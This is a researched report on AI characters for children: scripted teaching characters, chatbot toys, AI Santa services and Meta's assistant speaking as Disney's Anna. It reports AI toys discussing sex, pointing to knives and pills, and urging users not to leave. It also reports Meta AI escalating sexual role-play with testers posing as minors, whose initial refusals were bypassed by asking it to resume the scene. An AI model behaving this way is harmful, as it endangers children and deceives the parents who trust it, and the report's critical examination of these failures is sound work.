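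All these studies tested children soon after a few short sessions. None shows whether the learning lasts, or how a year of conversations with Elinor would affect a child's trust in her.

### Why Elinor stays in role

The AI in Elinor transcribes and sorts children's answers but does not write her lines. After speech recognition transcribes an answer, another program puts it into one of several categories. The researchers drew up these categories in advance, partly from answers children gave in pilot tests. Elinor then gives the reply written for that category.

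When Elinor asks what made the car go faster, for example, the categories include its shape, its colour and its engine. A child who mentions the shape gets praise and a short explanation of streamlining. A child who gives another answer hears the question again with three choices, and if that doesn't work, Elinor explains. If the child stays silent, she says she is curious about what they think, then explains and moves on.

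The story resumes after each short exchange, so Elinor can't drift out of character over a long conversation as a language model can. The software's sorting of children's answers closely matched a human researcher's, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. When it mishears a child, the worst it can do is play the wrong prepared reply, from dialogue that PBS KIDS's science advisers vetted.

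The drawback is that Elinor can't follow up a child's good idea. She asked one child whether boxy or pointy things move more slowly through air, and the child replied, "We need to have wings". A teacher might have built on that reply, since it is a reasonable thought in a lesson about air. Elinor repeated her hint and asked again, and when the child did not know, she gave the answer. Xu and colleagues think that generative AI, which composes new replies, could respond to such answers more precisely. They also think it may be too early to use it widely in children's media, because researchers need to establish that it is safe and teaches well.

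### Toys that make up their replies

Toy companies already sell many talking toys that use a language model to compose each reply, and the child can raise any subject. Most of these toys play an invented animal or robot, so children don't know them at first the way they know Dora from television, but the experiments with toddlers suggest that children can soon get to know a character by playing with it.

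The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four such toys for its 2025 report *Trouble in Toyland*. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Miko's robot Miko 3 and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI, and gives their intended age range as 3 to 12. Adult researchers held the conversations, so the results show what the toys can say, not what children have heard from them.

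Some of the toys discussed sex in depth or gave advice on where to find matches and knives. Kumma performed worst. It also told the researchers where to find pills and plastic bags, according to FKKS's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. One toy brought up sexual ideas that the researchers had not mentioned, according to passages from PIRG's report that FlowingData (2025) reproduces. When the researchers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Dora's game, by contrast, ended with a birthday party after about ten minutes.

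OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a time. Curio told CapRadio that it supported clearer industry standards, including emotional safeguards and independent evaluation (*Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026).

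The children's advocacy group Fairplay issued an advisory against AI toys the same month. Its programme director, Rachel Franz, warned of "false trust and friendship", among other harms, in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Franz also complained that companies had released everything "with no regulation and no research", and pointed to Mattel's partnership with OpenAI. Mattel owns Barbie, so the partnership could put a language model behind a character millions of children already know. The Dora and Elinor studies provide little evidence about how children would respond to a Barbie who can discuss anything.

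Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, with accounts set to ages between 6 and 13. It rated AI toys an "unacceptable risk" for trustworthiness. CapRadio reported that in a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one.

One reason for the failures may be that toymakers start with a chatbot for adults and add a children's persona. Da Costa reports in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that in March 2026 PIRG found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT, which was unsuitable for children under OpenAI's own policies. PIRG's researchers built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes.

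PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda also explained how to light a match, with safety tips. Alilo, which sells its bunny for children as young as three, had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the toy failed PIRG's tests in 2025. Kumma, however, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Its change suggests that an open-ended toy can improve a great deal in a year, at least on subjects that testers are known to try.

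A few days after that report, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show they are safe. They had found over 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site. Some listings advertised toys that could copy a family member's voice, so a stuffed animal could sound like a parent or grandparent. Amazon replied that sellers must comply with the law, and eBay said it continually reviews its policies. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), on the blog toynews-online.biz, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled two of the toys that PIRG tested, but the blog is a weak source for this.

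### Would the benefit survive without the script?

The researchers who worked with Dora and Elinor measured how much children learned, while PIRG measured dangerous replies to adults. Nobody has reported how much children learn from Kumma. Elinor's test scores and the panda's advice about matches therefore don't show that scripts are good and language models bad.

The Dora and Elinor experiments suggest that characters teach better when they ask good questions and their replies correct mistakes. A familiar character also seems to help a little, mainly when children have to apply a lesson in a new situation. The effect of having a script is unknown, because every version in every experiment had one.

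A language model could plausibly do as well as the script or better. It can ask questions, reply at the right moment and explain a mistake, and it would respond sensibly to a remark about wings. In an earlier experiment by Xu's group, children aged three to six understood a story about equally well whether they discussed it with a person or with AI software that asked prepared questions.

The main reason for doubt is that children learned from Dora by talking about sums. Her small talk had no measurable effect on their learning, and small talk is a large part of what a toy companion offers. A toy with no lesson to return to can respond warmly to everything a child says and teach very little. Xu and colleagues' Elinor also controls when each conversation starts and stops, whereas a toy may be designed to keep a child from leaving.

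A more direct test would keep Elinor's voice, episodes and questions the same but have a language model write her replies to half the children. If those children learned as much as the others, the script would matter mainly for safety. A more cautious version could have the model interpret each child's answer and then choose from replies that people had approved.

Researchers would still need to test safety separately, because the child's bond with the character could make mistakes worse. If children are more likely to apply what Dora teaches them to real stickers, they might also be more likely to apply what she says about matches to real matches. No study has tested this, and none could safely do so with real matches.

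Even a well-behaved toy can give a child too little to do. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often break this rule. Elinor leaves the child even less freedom, since she picks the subject and asks all the questions. That matters less in a television episode, where the child would otherwise only watch. A talking stuffed animal, however, may replace one whose voice and opinions the child has to invent.

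### California's pause

California will ban most toys of this kind from January 2027 until the end of 2030. The Assembly passed the ban by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), and the governor signed it in September. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, says the pause will give lawmakers time to update the rules before the toys reach children. The California Retailers Association opposed it. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that consumer advocates now want other states to ban the toys too.

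The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers any physical product for play by children under 16 that contains a companion chatbot. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot inside a video game does not count if it can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

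The ban does not affect Elinor's episodes because they are videos. A stuffed Elinor with the same script would be a toy, but ten prepared exchanges about a cardboard car probably do not amount to a relationship. If the manufacturer replaced the script with a language model that remembered the child's name and what happened at school, it almost certainly could not sell the toy in California.

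## AI Santas, from Microsoft's 2007 chatbot to today's video calls

California's ban applies to physical toys, so it doesn't cover most AI Santas, which children reach by phone or video call. Unlike with talking bears, parents usually want the child to believe that the Santa is real. They tell the child the Santa story, and a company then supplies a Santa who can hold a conversation. Research suggests that the story itself does children little lasting harm. But that research is about a Santa whom children meet briefly before Christmas, while some AI Santas remember the child and send messages between calls.

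### Microsoft's Santa and the pizza

Microsoft put a Santa chatbot on Windows Live Messenger, its instant-messaging service, on 13 December 2006. Children could ask it about the reindeer, share their wish lists and find out whether they were naughty or nice. Microsoft's *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006) presented the chat as something parents and children would do together.

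Microsoft reactivated Santa in early December 2007. Soon afterwards, a reader of The Register, a technology news site, reported that Santa had brought up a sexual topic with the reader's underage nieces while chatting about eating pizza (Mintz, 2007, *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa*). One of the site's writers got the same result by repeatedly offering Santa pizza. Infopackets' *Microsoft's Santa on the Naughty List* gives the approximate sequence. The first time the user typed "eat it", Santa declined, saying it didn't eat things. The second time, it suggested finding someone else to eat it. The third time, it replied as if the words were sexual, saying the topic was fun to talk about but asking to change the subject.

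Microsoft first removed the language from what it called the agent's "automated script". After that, Santa answered sexual remarks by suggesting another subject, according to Consumerist's *Microsoft Releases Dirty Santa Chatbot On Unsuspecting Children!*. But the company was "not completely satisfied", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List*, and it shut Santa down the day after the writer's test. A spokesman, Adam Sohn, blamed someone "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do". His explanation may fit the writer's test, but it doesn't fit the conversation two girls had with Santa about pizza, if their uncle's account is right.

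The software probably matched each message against a list of expected phrases and sent back a prewritten reply. The worst reply seems to be a brush-off meant for adults who repeatedly type "eat it" as a crude insult. Sohn told Mintz that some Messenger bots had lines for fending off inappropriate messages, and that cheeky bots might repeat a user's words. Santa did this when the writer called it a "dirty bastard", replying, "I think you're dirty bastard". The missing "a" suggests that the software pasted the user's words into a template.

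If this reading is right, a feature meant to deflect sexual talk introduced it to children. Sohn said Microsoft hadn't known the language was in Santa's code and didn't suspect an employee prank. The developers may have built the Santa character using stock replies from a bot for adults, but this is a guess.

A language model would probably interpret the messages about pizza correctly, because it takes the earlier messages into account. But its failures are harder to remove. Microsoft's engineers could find and delete the offending line, whereas a language model generates each reply afresh and can answer the same message differently next time. Testing can only put an upper limit on how often it fails. If a company runs 1,000 test conversations without a bad reply, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 bad conversations in a million. This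 assumes the testers talk the way children do.

When Common Sense Media tested AI toys, it judged 27% of their replies inappropriate for children. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of AI Santas.

### Santas for sale

For some years, automated Santa calls were simpler. In 2016 the cloud company Twilio offered a call in which a squeaky-voiced elf asked children what they wanted, with the recording emailed to a parent, according to Fortune (2016).

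Tavus, which makes video characters for live conversation, launched a much more capable Santa in 2024. It could see as well as hear, and use was limited to five minutes a day. During a test for HotHardware's *This AI Santa Claus Is So Realistic You Can Skip The Trip*, it recognized a half-hidden cat tree in a badly lit room and inferred that the reviewer liked animals.

The 2025 version could also talk by text or voice. Anyone could talk to it for three minutes a day without an account, while account holders got "unlimited" conversations, long-term memory and a Santa that would contact them if they forgot to get in touch. Tavus promoted it as a friend "who also happens to run the holiday season". The company said millions of people had talked to its Santa the year before, but not how many were children. Quartz (2025) called the product "a sales funnel".

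Other companies sell calls, as telephone lines did in the 1990s. According to Quartz, Call Santa Live charged $5 for five minutes and $25 for 45, while SantaCall charged $3.99 for two minutes but counted only the time Santa spoke. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, offered calls in 29 languages and gave $2 per call to charity, up to $11,000. ChatGPT offered a short video instead of a call. A user who sent a present emoji and a selfie got back a clip in which Santa addressed them and playfully judged their behaviour, apparently based on their past chats.

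Many paid calls depend on a form that a parent fills in beforehand. SantaPhoneCalls.com advertised a Santa who "knows their name, wishes, and favorite things", at prices from $9.95, according to WOKV. A reporter for The Daily Beast tried a service with the same slogan and listed a dead pet fish, Ketchup, on the form. The AI Santa asked how Ketchup was doing, offered condolences when she said the fish had died, and moved on to reading and writing. It then said goodbye without asking what she wanted for Christmas. When she objected, it apologised and asked, but the call cut off before she could answer, which she found funny but a child might not.

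Santa's Magical Telephone is a red rotary-style phone for children aged three and up that sells for about $100 with an hour of talk included. During a test for GearBrain's *Santa's Magical Telephone Review*, Santa delighted a child by asking, "Still like Paw Patrol?" On another call, Santa mentioned how many minutes were left and suggested buying more, which the reviewer complained briefly broke the illusion. It may not break the illusion for a child who believes, since the request comes from Santa. The phone could fall under California's ban because it is a physical product for children that remembers earlier conversations.

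### How children believe, and how they stop

Most parents willingly take part in this deception. In *Why Santa but not witches?*, Yoo, Jiang and Rosengren (2025) surveyed 486 American parents of children aged three to eight. About 88% said their child believed in Santa, and 85% encouraged the belief, mostly because they saw fantasy beliefs as fun and a normal part of childhood.

Children differ in how real they think a man dressed as Santa is. The psychologists Thalia Goldstein and Jacqueline Woolley studied children aged three to ten at a Connecticut museum with a live Santa. According to George Mason University's *What kids understand about Santa Claus* (2017), 40% believed he was the real one. Another 40% thought he wasn't but had some magical qualities, 15% thought he was in contact with the real Santa, and 5% thought he was just a man in a costume. The more Santas children had seen,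 the more likely they were to think the one in front of them was real, which Goldstein attributes to Santa's supposed ability to be everywhere. If the same applies on screens, seeing more AI Santas could make children more likely to think each one is real.

In *Debunking the Santa myth*, Mills and colleagues (2024) asked 48 children aged six to 15 and 383 adults how they had stopped believing. In both groups, the average age at which they stopped was about eight. Most had come to doubt partly because of something other people told them, and some had noticed evidence or reasoned it out. About a third of the children and half of the adults remembered some negative feelings, but these were generally short-lived. The great majority said they would celebrate Santa with their own children or already did. Yoo and colleagues note that most of the adults also said finding out had not damaged their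 trust in their parents.

In an earlier study, *Encounter with reality* (1994), Anderson and Prentice interviewed 52 children who had stopped believing in Santa. The children had generally worked out the truth for themselves at seven and felt mostly positive about it, while their parents were mostly sad. In *Let Your Kids Believe in Santa Claus* (2014), Woolley argues that working it out empowers children, who can then help keep the story going for younger siblings.

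AI Santas could interfere with this process. Older children have harder questions for Santa, such as how he fits inside a chimney, according to Science News' *The science behind kids' belief in Santa*. A language model will answer fluently every time, whereas a man in a costume may fumble, so the child may take longer to stop believing. In the research by Mills and colleagues, people whose parents had promoted Santa more heavily were more likely to remember negative feelings. Adults who remembered only negative feelings tended to have found out later and more abruptly. These are correlations, based partly on distant memories, and the usual harm seems to be a brief disappointment.

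The loss could be greater with an AI Santa that has become a friend. A child who learns the truth about the Santa at the shopping centre gives up a belief about a near-stranger. If she has talked to the same AI Santa every evening in December, she may also feel that she has lost someone who knew her. No research on Santa belief covers this, because earlier Santas could not keep up that kind of relationship.

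### What parents agree to

The philosopher David Kyle Johnson objects less to the Santa story than to how far some parents go to prolong it, including denying their children's growing suspicions, according to ABC News' *The truth behind Santa Claus, as seen by grown-ups*. An AI Santa makes such denials easy because it can keep saying that the sleigh flies long after a tired parent would have given in.

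Parents can still reasonably agree to the main falsehood, that Santa exists. They know what it is and roughly when it will end, and the evidence suggests that it is mostly harmless. It is much less clear that they have agreed to everything else the system might make up while playing him. If a girl asks Santa to make her grandfather better, a language model playing a kind, magical man might promise to do it. Her parents agreed to a story about presents, and may not know about the promise until she repeats it.

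Parents also disagree about how children should find out that Santa isn't real. When Yoo and colleagues interviewed 39 parents in 2012, 18 wanted children to discover the truth about fantasy figures on their own, and 15 wanted parents to help them. An AI Santa would take that decision away from both groups if it bluntly told a six-year-old the truth or assured a doubtful nine-year-old that Santa was real.

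### Does "I'm an AI Santa" tell a child anything?

Tavus's co-founder, Hassaan Raza, has said that the company's Santa always discloses that it is an AI when asked, and that the company does not pretend it is the real Santa if there is any confusion. But the company's announcement of the 2025 version began with the claim that "Santa is real" and ended with "He is real. He remembers. He cares." A child who hears this read aloud will not recognise it as advertising, as an adult would.

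The 2024 version's answers had the same problem. When a reporter for BigDATAwire (2024) asked which AI technology it used, it correctly named Tavus's video system, then added that the elves did not use AI agents and that Mrs Claus fully supported being married to an AI. The reporter could recognise an honest answer followed by a joke, but a five-year-old who believes in Santa would take it to mean that Santa, who has a wife and elves, is also something called an AI.

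In the museum study, four in five children either thought the man was Santa or believed he had magical powers of his own, and most of the rest thought he was in touch with the real Santa. A child with such beliefs could easily take "AI Santa" as the name of another magical helper, especially if the system adds that it carries the spirit of Santa. A parent would understand from this answer that Santa is an AI, but a child who still believes is more likely to hear it as a new detail in the story.

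Disclosure only when asked has a further weakness, because a child who believes in Santa has little reason to ask. Tavus' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is stricter for customers who build their own characters, requiring them to tell users "clearly and prominently" when they are dealing with AI "rather than a real human". Even this rule doesn't address the child's mistake, since she may already think that Santa is no ordinary human. To correct her, the system would have to tell her that Santa isn't there at all, which her parents don't want.

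It might be better to give parents a full explanation before the first call and have Santa refer sincere questions to them. If a child asks, "Are you really real?", the system could reply that this is a good question for Mum or Dad. This would keep it from telling new lies just as the child starts to doubt, though it would not tell her the truth. Researchers could test how children interpret different answers by asking them the museum study's question after a call: is this the real Santa, a magical helper, someone who talks to Santa, or none of these?

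### Compared with the Santa at the shopping centre

A human Santa also lies about who he is, asks children what they want, helps sell things and frightens some children. Brendan Smith, who co-founded the service that The Daily Beast tried, called the traditional visit "outdated and awkward" and said that sitting on a stranger's lap often ends in tears. Raza says that Tavus has had good feedback from families abroad who may have no Santa to visit. These arguments are reasonable, though both people have something to sell. A five-minute call on speakerphone, with a parent listening, is not very different from a call from an uncle pretending to be Santa.

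The comparison fails when the visit has no time limit. At a shopping centre, the queue limits how long each child gets, and a parent is usually a few steps away. An AI Santa with unlimited time can talk to a child alone in a bedroom, about anything, on any evening. Raza says parents should supervise at all times and the product requires adult access. Constant supervision is realistic for one call on Christmas Eve, but few parents will sit through hours of conversation, and supervising is even harder when the Santa contacts the user first.

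Memory is easier to defend. Raza points out that a child who met Santa twice would be disappointed if he had forgotten her. Santa's questions about Paw Patrol are harmless enough, and grandparents ask them too. But memory also makes Santa more convincing and gives the child a reason to return, which strengthens the effect of the extra time. An AI Santa that remembers the child, checks in and never runs out of time is a companion chatbot, and parents should judge it as one.

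The Microsoft case shows the value of having an adult nearby. The girls' uncle found out what Santa had said and told a journalist, and Santa was offline soon afterwards. If no adult had known, the line might have stayed in the script until Christmas. Recordings can partly make up for an absent parent, but they also leave a company with the child's voice on file. The Magical Telephone's optional dashboard gives parents short summaries, such as that Santa discussed reindeer games and praised good behaviour, but summaries that short could easily leave out something a parent needed to see.

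### What Santa learns, and who keeps it

Children expect Santa to know their names, where they live and how they have behaved, so telling him more may not feel like giving away personal information. Quartz describes him as "a trusted character with a built-in excuse to gather context". On the App Store, *Speak to Santa™ Christmas Call* lists what its Santa knows about each child, including name, age, month of birth, home location and favourite colour. A live microphone also picks up other people. When the Quartz reporter shouted "Banjo, no!" at a dog that had stolen some socks, Tavus's Santa apparently heard "angel" and suggested putting one on top of a snowman.

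SantaCalls.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes in unusual detail which companies handle a call. The operator, LEMA Logic on the Isle of Man, asks for a parent's consent and collects the child's first name, the parent's name and email address and, for phone calls, a phone number. The American company Retell AI runs and transcribes the call, and another, Deepgram, transcribes the recording again. OpenAI's software then tidies the transcript, picks out the child's wishes and suggests gifts. Two more companies handle email and hosting. LEMA Logic promises to delete recordings and transcripts within 30 days and says its contracts forbid these companies from training AI on them.

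The call is free, and LEMA Logic earns a commission, typically 4–8%, when parents buy through links in the wish-list email. Let's Call Santa also sends parents links to the gifts their child mentioned, some of which can earn it money from Amazon. SantaCall has promised a wish list "ranked by enthusiasm", according to Quartz. A company that earns commission makes more if Santa draws out more wishes, and neither the child nor a distracted parent would easily notice a nudge, though nobody has shown that these Santas steer children towards expensive presents.

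In 2025, Tavus added a Santa to its range of AI companions. *Charlie's PALs Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026) covers that range, which Tavus now classes as a legacy product. In the terms, Tavus warns that the service "has not been thoroughly tested" and could lead to the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Such warnings are common for unfinished software, and only adults may accept the terms, but Tavus offered the Santa to parents to share with their children.

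A company can't control what a child tells Santa, and she might wish for her parents to stop fighting. LEMA Logic says it does not expect sensitive information, because the calls are about Christmas wishes. If a child mentions her surname, school or address, the company's software is supposed to remove it from the transcript. In its policy, the company promises this only for transcripts. The recording can stay online for up to 30 days, at a link that parents may share with family and friends.

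## Meta's chatbot in the voice of a Disney princess

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) reported that Meta's AI assistant had talked about romantic encounters as Princess Anna, a heroine of Disney's film *Frozen*, in the voice of the actress who plays her. Any company can sell an AI Santa because nobody owns the character, but Disney's ownership of Anna ought to limit who can make her talk to children. The case shows that the owners of characters and voices have real power to protect children from a misused persona, but tend to use it only after somebody else has found the problem.

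### What the Journal tested

Meta made deals worth up to seven figures with Kristen Bell, Judi Dench, John Cena and other celebrities for the right to use their voices. Users of Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, could have it speak in one of those voices. People familiar with the deals told the Journal that Meta had promised to keep the voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, also says the contracts restricted such use.

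The Journal began testing the chatbots in January 2025, after learning that some Meta employees were worried about them, and held hundreds of conversations over several months. The testers posed as users of different ages, so no real children were involved, as in PIRG's toy tests. Some of their Instagram accounts listed the user's age as 13, the minimum for using the assistant, and some testers also began by stating an age and school grade.

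Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with these supposed minors and sometimes escalated it. It often refused at first or suggested something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers regularly got past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Using a celebrity voice made no difference. In Cena's voice, the assistant took a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl through a graphic sexual scene. In Bell's voice, it spoke of love to a user presented as a 12-year-old boy, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

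One tester asked the Cena version what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The chatbot described Cena's arrest and the end of his career. The Journal took this as a sign that the chatbot was aware of doing wrong, but a plausible next scene in a story isn't enough to show that. Still, if the model could identify the scene as a crime, a filter built on a similar model could probably have blocked it.

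### How Bell's voice became Anna's

Meta did not need to build an Anna chatbot, because its language model could write her lines on request and the assistant spoke them in Bell's voice, which audiences already knew as Anna's. The model had presumably learned about Anna from writing about *Frozen*. Meta's deal with Bell covered only the sound of the assistant's replies. The Journal says the assistant played the actors' film roles "when asked".

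Bell could license her voice but not the character of Anna, which Disney owns. Disney said it would never "authorize Meta to feature our characters in inappropriate scenarios" and demanded that Meta stop immediately. In its statement, Disney did not say whether it had allowed Meta to use Anna in any other way, but nothing in the Journal's report suggests that it had.

While an adult who chooses Kristen Bell's voice knows that it belongs to an actress, a five-year-old who picks up a parent's phone and hears the voice say it is Anna will probably believe it. Teenagers won't make that mistake, but they may still be fond of Anna. The Journal's tests showed that the famous voice did not make the assistant more careful, but they can't show whether fondness for the character would make a real child more likely to go along with a romantic scene.

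### Were the tests unfair?

Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman said the scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and referred to people who "spend hours manipulating our products".

Meta was right that the tests do not show how often this happens. The reporters were looking for failures, and the article does not report how many of the hundreds of conversations went wrong. Even that count might not apply to teenagers, since adults trying to provoke a chatbot may behave very differently from teenagers. Meta could have used its own records to estimate how often registered teenagers ended up in such conversations, but the article includes no estimate from the company.

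Adversarial tests can show that a failure is possible and how much effort it takes. Meta's reply is unconvincing about the effort, because one of its employees had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if told that the user was 13. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the team was being too cautious. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

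Rare failures also matter for a product this popular. Nearly a billion people were using Meta AI every month by May 2025, so a failure that affected one user in a million would still affect almost a thousand people a month.

In its reply, Meta also treats the person who pushes the chatbot as an outsider attacking it, when a curious 14-year-old might do the same thing. Judge Bryan Biedscheid made much the same point after New Mexico took Meta to trial over harm to children. In his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), he noted that Meta had spent considerable time explaining how often adolescents get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they and others did not use its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

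After the Journal shared its findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. But shortly before publication, testers found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual role-play when a user said they were underage. The new block apparently depended on the birthday given for the account, so it would not protect a child who had entered a false one.

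### What Meta's own rules allowed

In May 2025, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and 27 other state attorneys general wrote to Meta, requesting answers by 10 June. They asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether users under 18 could still access it, and whether the company planned to stop this. The letter relied on the Journal's reporting, so it added legal pressure but no new evidence. None of its six questions was about the use of celebrities' voices or Disney's characters.

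In August, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The 200-page document, written for the people building and training Meta's chatbots, defined which replies were acceptable, though not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News.

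Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Markey called it "inexplicable" that the company had ever included them.

The document badly weakens Meta's defence. If the written rules allowed romantic conversations with children, a tester did not have to manipulate the assistant to get one. But the rules do not fully explain the Journal's results, because the graphic scenes went well beyond "romantic or sensual".

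### Limits on characters, and limits on conduct

In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and get some information about what the teenagers discussed, according to Fortune (2025). These controls had still not arrived on 23 January 2026, according to a correction in Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). That day, Meta said it would soon suspend teenagers' access to all the characters. WTOP's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reported that the suspension would cover anyone who had given a minor's birthday and anyone Meta's age-prediction software suspected of being a teenager. Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) reported that Meta planned a replacement for teenagers that would stick to topics such as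 education, sport and hobbies.

When Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, they kept access to the Meta AI assistant, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). The assistant was the product that had spoken as Anna. Removing ready-made characters does little if a user can ask the general assistant to play one. Whether a teenager can still get the assistant to play a romantic Anna depends on how well its own restrictions work.

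In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court took a better approach by limiting what Meta's chatbots do, whichever character they play. It ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with the chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors. The judge based this partly on an expert's testimony about how people can misuse the chatbots. He did not estimate how many children the chatbots had harmed, and most of the case was about social media.

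The order is also limited to five years and to New Mexico, and it doesn't cover WhatsApp, even though the assistant is available there too. Meta said it would appeal, and Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

Later that month, the California Attorney General (2026) announced a proposed settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for minors. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the deal but said it lacked his state's direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. He was already drafting a state law on chatbots.

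### Disney's letter to Character.AI

Disney can act without waiting for a new law. In September 2025, it demanded that Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to chatbots, stop using Disney characters without permission. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) quotes Disney's complaint that the chatbots "mislead and confuse consumers, including vulnerable young people" into believing they are talking to its characters. Disney also worried about lasting damage to its brand, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and cited a report in which two advocacy groups accused the platform's chatbots of grooming and sexual exploitation.

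Character.AI removed Disney characters in response to Disney's cease-and-desist letter, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*. The removal may have been incomplete, since users could still find Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson in early October, according to the Synnistry blog post *What Disney's Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*.

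Owners of other characters have to make their own demands. Kentucky alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that Character.AI had chatbots modelled on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). It is also unclear whether copyright law obliges a platform to remove such chatbots, so a small company with less money for lawyers might not get the same result as Disney.

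Finding the misuse is even harder because the conversations are private. Disney's letter to Character.AI drew on the work of advocacy groups, and journalists exposed what Meta's assistant was saying as Anna. A company that owns characters could hire its own testers, but they would be looking for damage to the characters and might miss a conversation that harmed a child without embarrassing the company.

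Owning a character has one advantage over relying on a platform's voluntary rules, because ownership survives a change of management at the platform. Character.AI is now in bankruptcy, and a coalition of 40 attorneys general has warned that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Disney would still own its characters and could send the buyer the same letter.

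### Darth Vader, with permission

A licence for both the voice and the character would have solved Disney's legal problem with Anna, but not controlled what she said. Epic Games found this out in May 2025, when it added an AI Darth Vader to its game Fortnite as part of an official Star Wars crossover. One of Google's models generated his lines, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, the late actor who made the role famous. His estate supported the project, according to Popverse. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* reports that before he died, Jones had also signed a deal with another company, Respeecher, allowing such use of his archived recordings.

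LeBlanc (2025) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games* that players soon got Vader to swear and use slurs. Epic released a fix the same week, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*. The permission did not prevent the failure, but it may have encouraged a quick repair, since Epic had partners to answer to. It also helped that so many people were trying to make Vader misbehave, whereas a child who hears something disturbing from a chatbot in private may not tell anyone.

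A few days later, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a labour complaint against an Epic subsidiary, objecting that the company had replaced performers' work with AI without notice or bargaining. By April 2026, according to Carcasole, Epic was letting people who build their own Fortnite worlds add AI characters to them. Checking thousands of characters made by other people is much harder than closely monitoring one Vader.

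### Personas that nobody owns

Protecting a brand often protects children too, but not always. Disney doesn't want Anna in a romantic scene with a 12-year-old, and neither do the child's parents. But Disney might not object to a polite, official Anna who kept a lonely child talking every evening, since that could make the child fonder of *Frozen*. An owner can use its control over a character to make something as careful as the scripted Elinor episodes, or to profit from more of the child's time.

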